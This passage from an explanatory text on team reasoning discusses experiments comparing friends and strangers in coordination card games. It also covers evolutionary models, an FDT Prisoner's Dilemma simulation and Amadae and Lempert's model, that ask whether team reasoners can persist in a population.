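In the first experiment, 629 British and American students played ten card games online with strangers. The researchers tried to give one group a sense of "we". This group counted words such as "we" and "our" in a passage, played with someone who shared their nationality and political preference, and knew that a single roll of a die might treble the winnings of both players. The other group counted words such as "they" and "their", knew nothing about their partners, and each had their own die roll.

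The treatment made students rate their partners as slightly more similar to themselves, but it had no detectable effect on how close they felt or on their choices. On average, 4.8 of the "we" group's ten choices were consistent with team reasoning, compared with 4.9 for the "they" group. Thom and colleagues note that many earlier findings about priming people with words have turned out to be false positives.

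Still, students who felt closer to their partner made more team-reasoning choices, whichever group they were in. The correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Perceived similarity had a correlation of 0.15. Controlling for similarity reduced the correlation with closeness only to 0.13, so feeling close seems to involve more than thinking the partner is similar. Both correlations are weak, and neither establishes causation.

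For the second experiment, the researchers asked people to bring a friend to the laboratory, then paired some with their friend and others with a stranger. This did change how close people felt to their partners, with friends averaging 4.5 on the seven-point scale and strangers 2.2. But over twenty games, friends made an average of 10.0 team-reasoning choices and strangers 9.6, a difference well within the range of chance. If identifying with a partner makes people team reason, the friends should have made many more. Closeness correlated with team reasoning among the 110 people playing with strangers, at 0.25, but not among the 102 playing with friends.

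Thom and colleagues then sorted the players by their patterns of choices:

| Pattern of choices | Playing with a stranger | Playing with a friend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team reasoning | 46.4% | 20.6% |
| Picking the highest number | 40.0% | 58.8% |
| Picking the lowest number or the odd one out | 13.6% | 20.6% |

About 40 per cent of the strangers in the online experiment were also in the team-reasoning group.

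The simplest membership view predicted the opposite. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends used best-response reasoning, trying to predict each other's choices from what they knew about each other, while strangers lacked that knowledge and asked what would be best for both. That would fit the example of Ann at the railway station, who turns to team reasoning because she can't predict Bob.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the other results and sorted the friends and the strangers separately. Friends and strangers made almost the same average number of team-reasoning choices, so much of the gap comes from where the cutoffs fell. In both columns, the team reasoners did not feel significantly closer to their partners than the other players did.

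Of the players who said they always picked the highest number, 88.7 per cent thought their partner had done the same, as did 65.6 per cent of those who said they looked for a card that stood out. But only 39 per cent of the pairs of friends, and 50 per cent of the pairs of strangers, reported the same strategy. When the researchers asked whether players cared more about matching or about points, friends expected their partners' answers to be closer to their own than strangers did, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.34. Their partners' actual answers didn't support this, and friends were no better than strangers at knowing what the other cared about. Friends and strangers also matched on about as many cards, 4.6 and 5.2 out of twenty respectively.

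People readily assume that others reason as they do, and knowing someone well seems to make them assume it more without making them right more often. This supports social projection as a description of how people think but weakens it as a justification, because a superrational player's argument works only if the players really do reason alike.

Closer players do cooperate more in games where their interests partly conflict. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends may cooperate in these games because they like each other and care about each other's payoffs. Liking your partner doesn't help with the cards, because both players always win the same amount.

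### A population that can recognise its own kind

Experiments on people who already have their habits of reasoning don't show whether a habit would survive among people who lack it. In two models that address this question, types of reasoner compete, and those that earn more become more common.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* describes a simulated population of 10,000 agents who meet at random and play one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7, mutual defection gives each player 4, and if only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of agents who always defect, as a causal decision theorist would, agents who always cooperate, and agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT). Before each game, every agent receives a signal about the partner's type that is right 90 per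 cent of the time. In each generation, 1 per cent of the agents die and 1 per cent reproduce, with the odds favouring those with higher payoffs, and 0.1 per cent change type at random.

An FDT agent works out the best output for each signal it might receive. It cooperates if the signal indicates its partner is also an FDT agent, and otherwise defects. In the first generation, the expected average payoff is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. The FDT agents eventually take over the population.

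FDT agents need a fairly accurate signal. With these payoffs, an agent does 3 better by defecting against any partner whose choice is independent of its own. It does 3 better by cooperating with an FDT partner that received the same signal, because their outputs change together. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only if such a partner is more likely than not. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, this requires a signal that is correct about 64 per cent of the time. In the simulation, FDT agents began to win at about 65 per cent. At 60 per cent or below, they always defected and spread no faster than the defectors.

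When the population started with about nine defectors for every FDT agent, the FDT agents still took over if agents could change type at random. Without these mutations, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. At that ratio, FDT agents that cooperate on a favourable signal average about 4.14 a game, only slightly more than the defectors' 4.03. Selection that replaces 1 per cent of the population each generation acts very slowly on such a small advantage.

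Without a signal, an FDT agent would have to rely on how common its type was, and it would cooperate when more than half the population followed FDT. But defectors would then earn 3 more per game than FDT agents, since both would meet the same mix of partners. Defectors would spread until FDT agents made up only half the population and stopped cooperating.

The FDT agents therefore win because they can recognise each other. How they reason about different outputs of their decision function matters much less. Any agents that cooperated only when the signal identified the other player as one of their own would earn the same, and such a signal could serve as assurance for Sugden's team reasoners. The result is evidence against always defecting, but it doesn't support FDT in particular.

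### A population that can't

In *The long-term viability of team reasoning* (Amadae and Lempert, 2015), players meet at random and get no signal of each other's type. Team reasoners always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always choose Hi in Hi-Lo. Individual reasoners always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Hi-Lo they choose Hi with some probability h, because best-response reasoning doesn't determine their choice there.

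Team reasoners always do worse than individual reasoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both meet the same partners and cooperating costs something. Call this cost c. They can make up for it only in Hi-Lo, so the result depends on x, the share of games that are Hi-Lo. With the payoffs from the station, an individual reasoner who meets a team reasoner loses 2 whenever he chooses Lo. In a population of team reasoners, a few individual reasoners can't spread if

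2x(1 − h) > c(1 − x).

Amadae and Lempert illustrate the model with c equal to 1 and h equal to 1/2. In this case, a population of team reasoners can keep out a few individual reasoners if more than half the games are Hi-Lo. A few team reasoners can spread among individual reasoners only if more than 80 per cent of the games are Hi-Lo. Between these two figures, the outcome depends on the initial share of each type. For example, if 60 per cent of the games are Hi-Lo, individual reasoners take over when they start as more than about 44 per cent of the population, and otherwise team reasoners do.

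A few team reasoners also can't spread among individual reasoners who choose Hi less than one time in three, however common Hi-Lo is. A newcomer who always chooses Hi would mostly meet people who choose Lo. The same threshold applied to Ann's choice between the warm room and the cold one.

The result is less encouraging for team reasoning than it first appears, because real people nearly always choose Hi. If h is 0.95 and c is 1, even a population of almost all team reasoners can keep individual reasoners out only if more than ten in eleven games are Hi-Lo. Amadae and Lempert's best answer is that games are harder to identify outside the laboratory. An individual reasoner may mistake a Hi-Lo for a Prisoner's Dilemma, as when a hunter stays home to steal the other's catch and both are badly hurt in the fight that follows. A team reasoner who made the same mistake would still have gone hunting.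 On this reading, 1 − h is the rate of such mistakes.

Amadae and Lempert also consider a flexible reasoner, who team reasons in Hi-Lo and defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This type beats the team reasoner unless switching between ways of thinking has a cost. They set the cost at k × x(1 − x), which is greatest when the two games are equally common. Team reasoners then win only if x is above c/k. Without a switching cost, evolution would favour people who team reason only when it benefits them individually.

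Bacharach's circumspect team reasoners do better because they take into account how common individual reasoners are. When a mismatch in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worse for the team than mutual defection, they cooperate only if there are enough team reasoners. In one of Amadae and Lempert's examples, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, they cooperate when individual reasoners make up less than half the population. Individual reasoners then exploit them and spread. Once individual reasoners make up more than half, the team reasoners defect too, and gain ground because they still do better in Hi-Lo. The population therefore stays close to an even split. The team reasoners have to know how common they are, but they don't have to recognise one another.
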